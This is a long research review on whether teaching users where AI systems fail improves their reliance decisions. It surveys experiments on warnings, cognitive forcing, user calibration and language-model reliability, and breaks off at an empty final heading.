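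The measured benefit of a lesson depends on what the comparison group knows about the AI. If the group already knows a lot, as in the IntegrAI experiments, the lesson can add less. If it knows nothing, the lesson looks more useful, but part of the gain may come from learning the AI's overall accuracy. Guo and colleagues treat misjudging this accuracy as a separate source of error, which an accuracy figure alone may correct. A good design would include a group that gets this figure and practices for the same amount of time, but is not taught any failure regions.

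Results also depend on what participants see when they decide. Those who see the AI's answer may doubt it without a lesson, as may have happened in the earlier MMLU experiment. Stringham and colleagues showed participants only the questions, so their result could be correct even if the lessons don't help people who can see the answers. Every group must also see the same information, unlike in the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues.

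Measuring relative AI reliance and self-reliance also requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. Outside experiments, many people ask the AI first. Having to answer first resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice and is one of the techniques the review lists as improving appropriate reliance. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much people overrely on AI in ordinary use.

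Many experiments are also too small to detect small gains reliably. In the MMLU experiment, groups of 50 had standard errors of about 1.7 points, so individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points. With that much variation, an experiment comparing two separate groups needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. It needs about 1,000 per group to detect a gain of 1.5 points, which is roughly what perfect use of the lessons might have added in the MMLU experiment. The studies in the review had 309 participants on average, usually divided among several conditions.

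The number of questions also matters, especially for measures that use only some of them. Relative self-reliance depends on four of Ana's 20 answers, so one different choice would change her score by 25 points. Someone who is never right when the AI is wrong has no score. Researchers can include more cases where people and the AI disagree, but then the test no longer resembles the work people will do with the AI.

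## Why does accurate knowledge often leave reliance unchanged?

Teaching users where an AI fails changes how likely they think it is to be right on those cases. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance also depends on how likely users think they are to be right themselves and how much they think is at stake. Users can therefore learn exactly where an AI fails and still accept its answers there, because they trust their own answers even less or because a mistake would matter little to them.

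### Five steps from a lesson to a better decision

Suppose the user of the translation app has learned that it does badly on messages about sports. The lesson improves her decision about a new message only if she gets through five steps:

1. Recall. She remembers the rule when the message arrives, perhaps weeks after the lesson.
2. Recognition. She notices that the message is about sports. She doesn't know French, so she has to judge this from the app's own English version, which may be garbled.
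3. Belief. She trusts the rule more than a fluent English sentence that seems to make sense.
4. A better answer. She can reach her cousin, who speaks French.
5. Effort. She thinks that getting the time of the match right is worth a phone call.

If any step fails, she acts on the app's translation just as she would have without the lesson.

Losses add up quickly in the example of the invented AI with 80% accuracy, which is right on 95% of cases outside its failure region and 35% of cases inside it. The region holds a quarter of all cases. If a person who is right on 70% of cases used the lesson perfectly, team accuracy would rise to 88.75%. Suppose instead that people remember the rule on 80% of the region's cases and recognize three quarters of those, or 60% of the region's cases. They overrule the AI on only half of the cases they recognize, because its answer looks convincing or the effort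 seems too great. They also wrongly overrule it on 10% of cases outside the region.

gain = region's share × share recognized × share acted on × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy in the region) − share of other cases × share wrongly overruled × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy there)

With these figures, the gain is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 35 − 0.75 × 0.1 × 25 = 2.625 − 1.875, or 0.75 of a possible 8.75 points, which brings team accuracy to 80.75%. The formula and rates are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The formula assumes that people overrule the AI at random within each group, but real users may do better by overruling the answers that look wrong to them.

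| What changes | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.75% |
| People recognize every case in the region | 82.5% |
| People act on every case they recognize | 83.4% |
| People never overrule the AI outside the region | 82.6% |
| People are right on 90% of the region's cases instead of 70% | 82.25% |
| People recognize and act on every case in the region and never overrule the AI outside it | 88.75% |

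Fixing one weakness recovers at most a third of the lost eight points, so an experiment that improves a single step may find almost no gain even if the improvement works. If scores varied as much as they did in the exam experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, researchers would need about 4,000 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.75 points. The gain would also disappear if people wrongly overruled the AI on 14% of the other cases instead of 10%.

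### Remembering the rule and recognizing the case

Experiments have barely tested recall, because most test people soon after the lesson. The evidence on recognition comes mainly from the study by Stringham and colleagues, in which people applied descriptions to subjects the descriptions did not fit and got worse at anticipating errors on those subjects.

Outside experiments, people may not look for risky cases at all. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff, reports that people trying to finish a task seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. The review says users may doubt an answer because it looks implausible or contradicts what they know, or because they know that the AI often gets this type of content wrong. Teaching users where an AI errs is meant to produce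 the second kind of doubt, but the review found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people became more careful when the risk of error was higher.

Of the 18 studies the review compares, only the one by Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. According to the review, these descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains. This overstates the result, because people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who used the AI without them. As of mid-2026, there was little new evidence on what people do when told exactly where a chatbot fails.

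People may also apply what they know about an AI to the wrong tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over unevenly from one task to another. The researchers warn that combining several functions of a language model in one interface can lead people to use it for tasks it does badly and avoid it for tasks it does well.

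One remedy is a program that recognizes the case and displays a warning. Suppose a program flags 80% of the cases in the invented AI's failure region and mistakenly flags 10% of the others. People would reach 85.1% accuracy if they answered every flagged case themselves and 82.6% if they answered half of them, both above 80.75%. In experiments, however, the warnings that Cabrera and colleagues placed next to cases clearly helped with only one of six weak groups, and the reminders that Mozannar and colleagues tested did not significantly improve accuracy.

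Needless warnings can also cause alert fatigue. If every answer from the invented AI carried a warning, 80% of the warnings would be on correct answers. That share would fall to about half if warnings appeared only where the imperfect program above flagged them, and to 35% if the program flagged the failure region perfectly. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, expect a disclaimer that never changes to cause alert fatigue, and suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially common. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice each, so the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer's effect wears off.

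### Believing the rule over a convincing answer

In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people adjust to the quality of an AI's advice over repeated conversations. People adjusted only when they learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong on every previous question persuaded people as well as one that had always been right.

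This finding supports teaching as much as it casts doubt on it. Participants who got feedback learned the AI's record and used it, while the others had no way to learn it. Everyday users often get no feedback either, so someone has to tell them where the AI fails. But the experiments don't show whether people would remember and apply a rule about one kind of question while the AI argued for its answer.

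Persuasive advice can also make people give up correct answers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without misleading advice. With the advice, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% in an art task for nonexperts and from 51.0% to 43.9% in a professional dermatology task. The researchers caution against comparing the two drops because the tasks and participants differed.

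In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). This suggests that many of them resisted advice in general rather than recognizing the bad advice. A lesson that increases this kind of resistance would act as a general warning, even if it described a specific region where the AI fails.

#### Warnings that change opinions but not decisions

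People can change what they say about an AI without changing how it influences them. The review of organizations' chatbots describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues where a warning about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. In another experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice.

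Bo and colleagues compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question on their own, got advice, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

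The table shows the results for the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the share of right advice that people accepted divided by the share of wrong advice they accepted, so a value of 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
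| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlights and implied answers made people reject significantly more wrong advice, but people also tended to accept correct advice less often. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence against the view that general warnings don't work. The effect did not appear with the jars, for which Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio in three ways. They compared the ratio with the control group's 12 times in all, so one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

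More information about the advice doesn't necessarily make people more selective either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 67.8% of the right advice with the simplest display of AI advice and 77.4% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They lost 0.88 points on wrong advice for every point gained on right advice, close to the one-for-one exchange that would result if they simply agreed with the AI more often.

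#### Evidence that beliefs do matter

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people do act on what they believe about an AI. Participants' belief that the AI would be correct was the strongest predictor of whether they left a decision to it, and the odds of doing so rose steeply with that belief. The researchers conclude that correcting beliefs may influence reliance more than small improvements in the AI's accuracy, and they suggest showing people examples of errors or how well the AI does in each domain.

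Belief and delegation are strongly associated, but that doesn't show that a belief taught in a lesson would affect reliance as much as one people formed themselves. If it did, a lesson that changed beliefs should change reliance too, and recall and recognition would be the weaker steps. The researchers also point out that people select and interpret evidence to fit their expectations, which may explain why some keep delegating to an AI after seeing it perform inconsistently.

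Designers could influence reliance without improving people's knowledge of the AI. Mozannar and colleagues describe a proposal to change the AI's displayed confidence so that people rely on it more in some cases and less in others, but they object that this deliberately misleads people about the AI's ability.

### Knowing when one's own answer is better

Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person has a better one. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%. On the other 37.9% of questions, both answers were wrong, so no lesson about when to rely on the AI could have helped.

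People also have to know that their own answer is better than the AI's. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI advisors' arguments for the truth were more persuasive than their arguments for false claims only in conversations with people who were already confident of the right answer. The two were equally persuasive to less confident people, who most need advice, and to people who saw only fixed hints.

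Users' confidence is also an unreliable guide. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice (p = 0.02). Users who get no feedback may therefore become more confident by making mistakes.

#### Overestimating oneself

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied whether people who overestimate their ability rely too little on AI. The 249 participants answered six logic questions with an AI that was right about two thirds of the time, then estimated how many they had gotten right. Some received a tutorial of four questions, with the correct answers and explanations of why their choices were wrong. All then answered six more questions.

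| Participants' estimate of their first score | Accuracy, first six questions | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Accuracy before and after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 73% → 55% |
| Correct | 61% | 53% | no significant change |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 46% → 51% (not significant) |

The tutorial appeared to correct people's estimates of themselves. Among those whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. But overall reliance did not change significantly. People who had overestimated themselves handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better afterward, while those who had underestimated themselves did much worse. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led this second group to think they were better than the AI.

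A simpler explanation is luck. People who did well on six questions by luck were more likely to have underestimated their score, and those who did badly by luck to have overestimated it. That luck is unlikely to repeat on the next six questions, so both groups should move toward the average even without a tutorial. After the tutorial, they scored almost the same, 55% and 51%. The before-and-after tests included only people who had taken the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of luck.

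The link between overestimation and low reliance is also ambiguous. People estimated their scores after seeing the AI's advice. Rejecting good advice lowered their scores, which made overestimates more likely. Overconfidence may cause people to ignore the AI, as He and colleagues argue, but ignoring the AI may instead make them look overconfident.

#### Comparing the person with the AI case by case

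*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested a remedy that doesn't require people to judge their own ability. Participants used five facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 20 predictions alone and wrote down the rules they used. The researchers modeled each participant's decisions and estimated, for each new case, whether the participant or the AI was more likely to be right. The 289 participants then made 20 more predictions, each in one of five conditions.

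| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
| Person alone | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Display of both estimates | 75.8% |
| First answer required where the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden where the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing people only the AI's confidence did not help, because they agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. With each of the three remedies, they accepted less wrong advice but not significantly less correct advice. General warnings mostly fail to produce this selective change. Requiring people to give their own answer first was significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence (p = 0.027), while the other two remedies narrowly missed significance (p = 0.078 for each).

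When the person was more likely than the AI to be right but the AI was also right, people did worse with its answer hidden than with either of the other remedies. Participants who often could not see the AI's answer may also have become used to deciding without it, since they did worse than the confidence group when the AI gave a correct answer with low confidence.

In these remedies, a program does much of what a lesson asks of the user. They need a record of each person's decisions, which is easy to collect when people make predictions from five facts but much harder when they ask a chatbot open questions. The researchers also warn that an inaccurate estimate could make a doctor confident in a wrong diagnosis.

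#### Another source of answers

Someone who can't improve on the AI's answer needs help from elsewhere, such as a colleague, a reference work or a professional translator. Han and colleagues did not test whether the translations they offered make a lesson about failure regions more useful. No other experiment described here compares people who received the same lesson with and without a second source of answers.

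People with access to other sources do not always do better than the AI. The review of organizations' chatbots cites a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues in which people without medical training used leading language models to identify conditions and decide what care they needed. They did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their usual resources. This suggests that a user who switches from a chatbot to a web search may be less accurate if the chatbot, used well, would have been right.

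### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers think this explains why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. For example, to check an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading question, a person still has to read much of the passage.

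In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes, where checking an explanation saved more work, but not on easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand.

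Mazes are unusually easy to check because a person can trace the suggested path. Many chatbot answers can't be checked so directly. A lesson about a failure region teaches people that checking is worthwhile but, unlike an explanation, doesn't make it easier.

Users can have little incentive to act on what they know about an AI's errors. Suppose a user earns ten cents for each right answer, as participants did in one experiment by Yin and colleagues. In the invented AI's failure region, answering alone raises the chance of being right from 35% to 70%, which is worth 3.5 cents. At a wage of $12 an hour, that pays for about ten seconds of work. In the exam experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people without an AI took about 30 seconds per question, so a participant who knew exactly where the AI failed could sensibly accept its answer anyway. Cabrera and colleagues paid no bonus for right answers,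 so their participants had even less reason to make the effort. A doctor with a patient at risk has far more reason, so these experiments may underestimate how much professionals would act on the same knowledge.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, while Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a strategic choice. The two views are compatible if people choose to save effort without intending to accept any particular error. They suggest different remedies, though. Users who don't notice the risk need a warning, but those who have decided that checking isn't worth the effort need an easier way to check or more reason to care about errors.

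#### Making people think first or making it easier to check

Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiment Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize, tested three forms of cognitive forcing, in which people had to request the AI's advice, decide before seeing it, or wait for it. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to get users to accept such designs.

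Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice does not protect people when that advice is wrong. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer each LSAT question first, yet the control group accepted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Requiring a first answer worked better in *Who Should I Trust*, but the program there required it only on questions where the person was more likely than the AI to be right.

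Extra effort can also make people less likely to follow good advice. When Bo and colleagues left out the final step of the calculation for the jars, people spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. They resisted bad advice more often, but the share who moved their estimates at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%.

Making answers easier to check seems more promising. According to the review of organizations' chatbots, source citations and noticeable inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. The review suggests that sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete. Lessons about where an AI tends to err could teach people when to open the sources, but none of these experiments tested lessons and sources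 together.

### Were the lessons accurate?

A lesson can also fail because its rule is wrong. Suppose the invented AI were right on 70% of the cases where a lesson told people not to rely on it. However well people remembered and followed the lesson, they would gain nothing by overruling the AI there, so ignoring the lesson would be good judgment.

This explanation is plausible for the exam experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, because IntegrAI's descriptions poorly matched known failure patterns in tests by Stringham and colleagues.

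The improvement in the user study by Stringham and colleagues doesn't rule it out, because people could have gained points by learning the descriptions as taught, including the mistakes in them.

The disappointing results with simulated AIs can't be due to inaccurate rules, because the experimenters planned those AIs' errors. Crowd workers who had written down the correct rules still made poor decisions about when to defer to the AI. In the work on fake reviews, accurate warnings did not help people with the affected cases, even though people no longer had to recall the AI's weakness or recognize where it applied. The cause must lie in the remaining steps or in the wording of the warnings.

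An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching one group rules that researchers have checked on new cases and another group rules that an algorithm produced. For each case, participants would say which rule applies and then decide whether to accept the AI's answer. A second source of answers would be easy to consult. If only the group with checked rules improved, the algorithm's rules would have been the problem. If neither group improved, the rules participants chose would show whether they had failed to recognize the cases or had recognized them and accepted the AI's answers anyway.

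## Can users be told where a general-purpose language model fails?

Most of the lessons described so far concerned an AI with one job, such as finding traffic lights or judging hotel reviews. A chatbot user may ask about a recipe, a tax rule and a broken spreadsheet. Researchers can still find such a model's failure regions within one narrow use, as they did for grade-school math, and teach them to people who use it that way. None of the experiments described here shows that a general list of weaknesses helps someone who uses a chatbot for many different tasks, and any such list can become wrong when the developer releases a new version.

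### No fixed set of tasks

The developer of a traffic-light detector knows roughly which photos it will receive. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the accuracy of such a model as a sum over all cases:

accuracy = Σ p(x) × t(x)

Here p(x) is how often case x comes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A language model has no fixed p(x), because what people ask it depends on what they believe it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the probability that a person gives question x to model f.

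A more capable model can then be less accurate on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who has tried the first model gives it only arithmetic, while someone who has seen the second solve a multivariable problem may give it all their math. If they do, and there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly and the second answers 200 of 300, or 67%.

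The second user is not necessarily worse off. The first user has to answer the 200 calculus questions alone, and does better only by getting more than 100 of them right. The second user could solve the problem by not using the second model for single-variable calculus, but would have to be told this, because few people would guess it.

Many uses also lack a test with known answers, so nobody can compute an error rate for them. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to reply to clients' emails. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people ask chatbots for career and relationship advice, which has no accepted standard for correctness, and that answers can be partly right. They also warn that a model's versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides its weaknesses in particular fields.

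Even where answers can be checked, a subject may be too broad a category for describing where a model fails. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on making predictions from data without any training examples. Performance varied greatly between tasks that used the same data set, and expertise in a subject did not explain the differences. The researchers conclude that users have to test a model on each prediction task they want to use it for. A user who learned that a model is "good at economics" would still know little about whether it can predict a particular economic figure.

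### Answers that change with the wording or the run

A description of a failure region assumes that a model performs similarly on similar questions, but small changes in wording can turn a language model's right answer into a wrong one. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions when the prompt changes slightly. The score of GPT-5, the most reliable model in the comparison, fell by 18.3%. Newer models were generally more reliable than older ones from the same developer. Llama 3.3 scored 71.0 on a reliability measure that uses ten versions of each prompt, while its predecessor, Llama 3.1, scored 57.1. Models that scored higher on the original prompts did not always score higher on reliability.

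Answers to the same prompt can also vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* tested twelve models three times each on a medical education task. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another.

This makes it hard for users to learn a model's limits by trying it out. If a model gets a question right on 70% of attempts, someone who asks three times will see three right answers about a third of the time, and may conclude that the model can be trusted on that question. Challenging the model's answer is not a reliable check either, because models sometimes withdraw correct answers.

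Researchers can deal with this variation by testing many wordings and runs and teaching users the average error rate. "The model is wrong on 30% of questions like this" would then be accurate, although a user who gets several good answers in a row may stop believing it.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa and colleagues measured how people judge a model from what they have seen it do. In a survey on Prolific, people read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

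For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the model's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates and showed those more often. BERT predicted whether an estimate would change with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler program that knew only whether the model had answered the other question correctly scored 0.60. People therefore generalize in fairly consistent ways that depend on the questions' content.

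According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). A failure on an easy question makes them doubt the model on harder ones, while a success changes little. Judging a person this way would be sensible, but it misled people about Llama 2, an open model from 2023. After seeing it answer a question about how much of their extra income people spend, participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. Llama 2 also worked out a player's final position in a puzzle about a soccer team, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

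To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's estimates matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, and b is the estimated chance of a correct answer. α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), so α = 1 stands for someone who needs to be 50% sure and α = 99 for someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

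| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best in the first column and worst in the last, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, matched them best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people who need high reliability may do worse with a more capable model.

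The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The scores in the last column differ by at most 0.013, and the researchers tested only 500 pairs of questions per model, so the order could easily be due to chance. The score also averages people's estimates and doesn't simulate their decisions. For example, someone who insisted on being 99% sure would hardly ever give the model a question they thought it had a 60% chance of getting right.

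In the last column, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was about the same for all eight models, so people had little warning of any model's errors.

The estimates in this comparison came from BERT, not directly from people, and they describe what people think after seeing a single answer from an unnamed model. Regular users see many more answers. Vafa and colleagues expect people's judgments to change as they become more familiar with language models, and they propose measuring how much lessons or interfaces improve these judgments.

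### Whether errors occur where people expect them

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested whether models fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, as people might expect. It covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest being the 2023 versions of GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and about science, and transformed text, for instance by shortening a meeting agenda. Each question came in 15 wordings. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the share of people expected to get it wrong.

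All the models did worse as questions became harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But users could not safely stop checking even on easy questions, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and is then surprised when it fails on "Add 3913 and 92", although it may succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

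The newer models also gave users fewer signs that they had failed. Early models often gave no usable answer to a question they could not handle. Versions trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models got hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, but they did not avoid them much more often.

In a second study, people judging a model's answers often accepted wrong ones, including on hard questions. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, because these answers are simple to check. A user might therefore do better with the rule "use the model where you can check the answer quickly" than with a rule about difficulty.

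Most participants in both studies were not experts. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or "sophisticated reasoning techniques". Current chatbots can use a calculator to add numbers, so the example of the failed sum may no longer apply.

#### Newer measurements

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (July 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models still failed on counting, simple logic and travel planning, partly because they relied on shortcuts and had trouble with long texts. The researchers also rewrote well-known puzzles to make their solutions trivial, and found that making a problem easier did not necessarily help, contrary to what a user would expect. Models have improved a great deal since then.

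Studies from 2026 disagree on how far models and people find the same things hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, in mathematics and programming, a model's internal measure of difficulty differs systematically from human judgments and changes with the settings used to generate the answer. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well models and people understood code that had been deliberately made hard to read. For four small reasoning models, tasks that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. For models trained for coding or for following instructions, the correlation was close to zero. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the differences between tasks unexplained, so people who predicted a model's failures from what they found hard themselves would often be wrong.

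In everyday reasoning, models seem to make the same mistakes as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in problems about cause and effect and found that the same changes caused errors in both people and models. For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one model's answers (Gemma 4 12B) matched those of individual participants as closely as the participants' answers matched each other.

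This kind of similarity doesn't make errors easier to catch, because if the model makes the same mistake the user would have made, the answer will look right to the user. A lesson could be especially valuable here because users can't discover the weakness on their own, but they would also have to learn how to answer the question correctly.

None of these newer studies had people predict where a model would fail, so they can't show whether the public has become better at it since 2024.

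### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues and first released in 2023, reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks the model can and can't do. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on different sides of it.

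Some of the consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the frontier. They had to use interview comments and financial data to write a memo that made and justified a recommendation, and human graders judged whether the recommendation was correct. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that such a task was hard to find because GPT-4 was so capable. The researchers settled on one that used the model's blind spots, so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer to a problem that people could solve.

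Consultants without AI got the task right 84% of the time. According to MIT Sloan, those with GPT-4 did 13 percentage points worse (about 71%), and those who had also received the overview did 24 points worse (about 60%). Dell'Acqua attributes the decline to people who would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation.

Teaching people about the model may not have made them rely on it too much. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two types of task and the three conditions, each group had about 126 people. The 11-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 then has a standard error of about six points, so it could be partly or wholly due to chance. The overview also taught people how to use the model, not which kinds of task it gets wrong. Someone who has just learned to write better prompts may feel more confident in the answers, or may get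 a more polished version of the same wrong answer. Neither explanation has been tested.

The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether people would follow an accurate warning, but it does show how hard it would be to write one. Experienced researchers had to search for a task that GPT-4 would reliably fail and people would reliably solve. An ordinary user could not have known that this memo was such a task. A general warning would also have made the consultants more hesitant on the other tasks, where GPT-4 improved their work.

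We also can't tell from this result how often such tasks come up, because the researchers picked this one for its difficulty. Newer models may be able to do it, but better models could still make the remaining errors more dangerous. Mollick describes another experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who worked with a high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgment.

### Disclaimers, documentation and system cards

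Chatbot users usually get a much shorter message than the consultants did, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In the experiments described earlier, general notices like this sometimes made people rely on the AI less, but mostly did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Developers also publish longer documents, such as the system card that accompanies a model's release and reports its test results, including tests of whether it could be dangerous. These documents mainly help specialists and companies that build products with the model. For a user, a benchmark score in a system card has the same limitation as any single accuracy figure. A warning that "the model may present false information confidently" doesn't help a user recognize a risky question.

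Developers commonly provide a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff comes close to identifying a failure region, because it lets a user tell before asking that a question about later events is risky. It is less useful for a chatbot that searches the web, which can answer many such questions correctly.

A more specific notice is possible for a narrow use. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models answered nearly all multiple-choice questions correctly, whether the questions were new or published, and in both languages tested. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability given new evidence) and questions about areas where the science is still changing. A genetics student could learn to recognize both kinds of question. The models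 also tended to give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so comparing two chatbots would not always reveal the error. The researchers warn that results on multiple-choice questions don't establish that a model is reliable in a clinic.

A notice that ordinary users could apply would have to identify a kind of question by features they can see beforehand, give the model's rough error rate on such questions, and name the model version it covers. None of the experiments described here gave users such a notice, or a system card, and then scored the decisions they made using a chatbot.

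Users would also need to know how to check an answer they doubt. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, watched 77 people recruited from two universities use a chatbot based on GPT-4 into which the researchers had planted plausible errors. To catch the errors, participants had to use common sense when ranking items for a survival quiz, check the article when summarizing it and search the web when planning a trip.

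People who let more errors into their final answers copied and pasted often, skipped reading the task carefully at the start and kept returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a wrong answer and asked a follow-up question, but accepted the answer anyway. People who let fewer errors through read the task first and edited what they pasted. The study can't show that these habits caused the errors, because carelessness or hurry could explain both. But it suggests that making people hesitate is not enough, and that a notice might work better if it told them where to check. Liu and colleagues propose a program that could watch for such behavior and intervene only when it appears, which would spare other users needless warnings.

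### Letting the model warn its users

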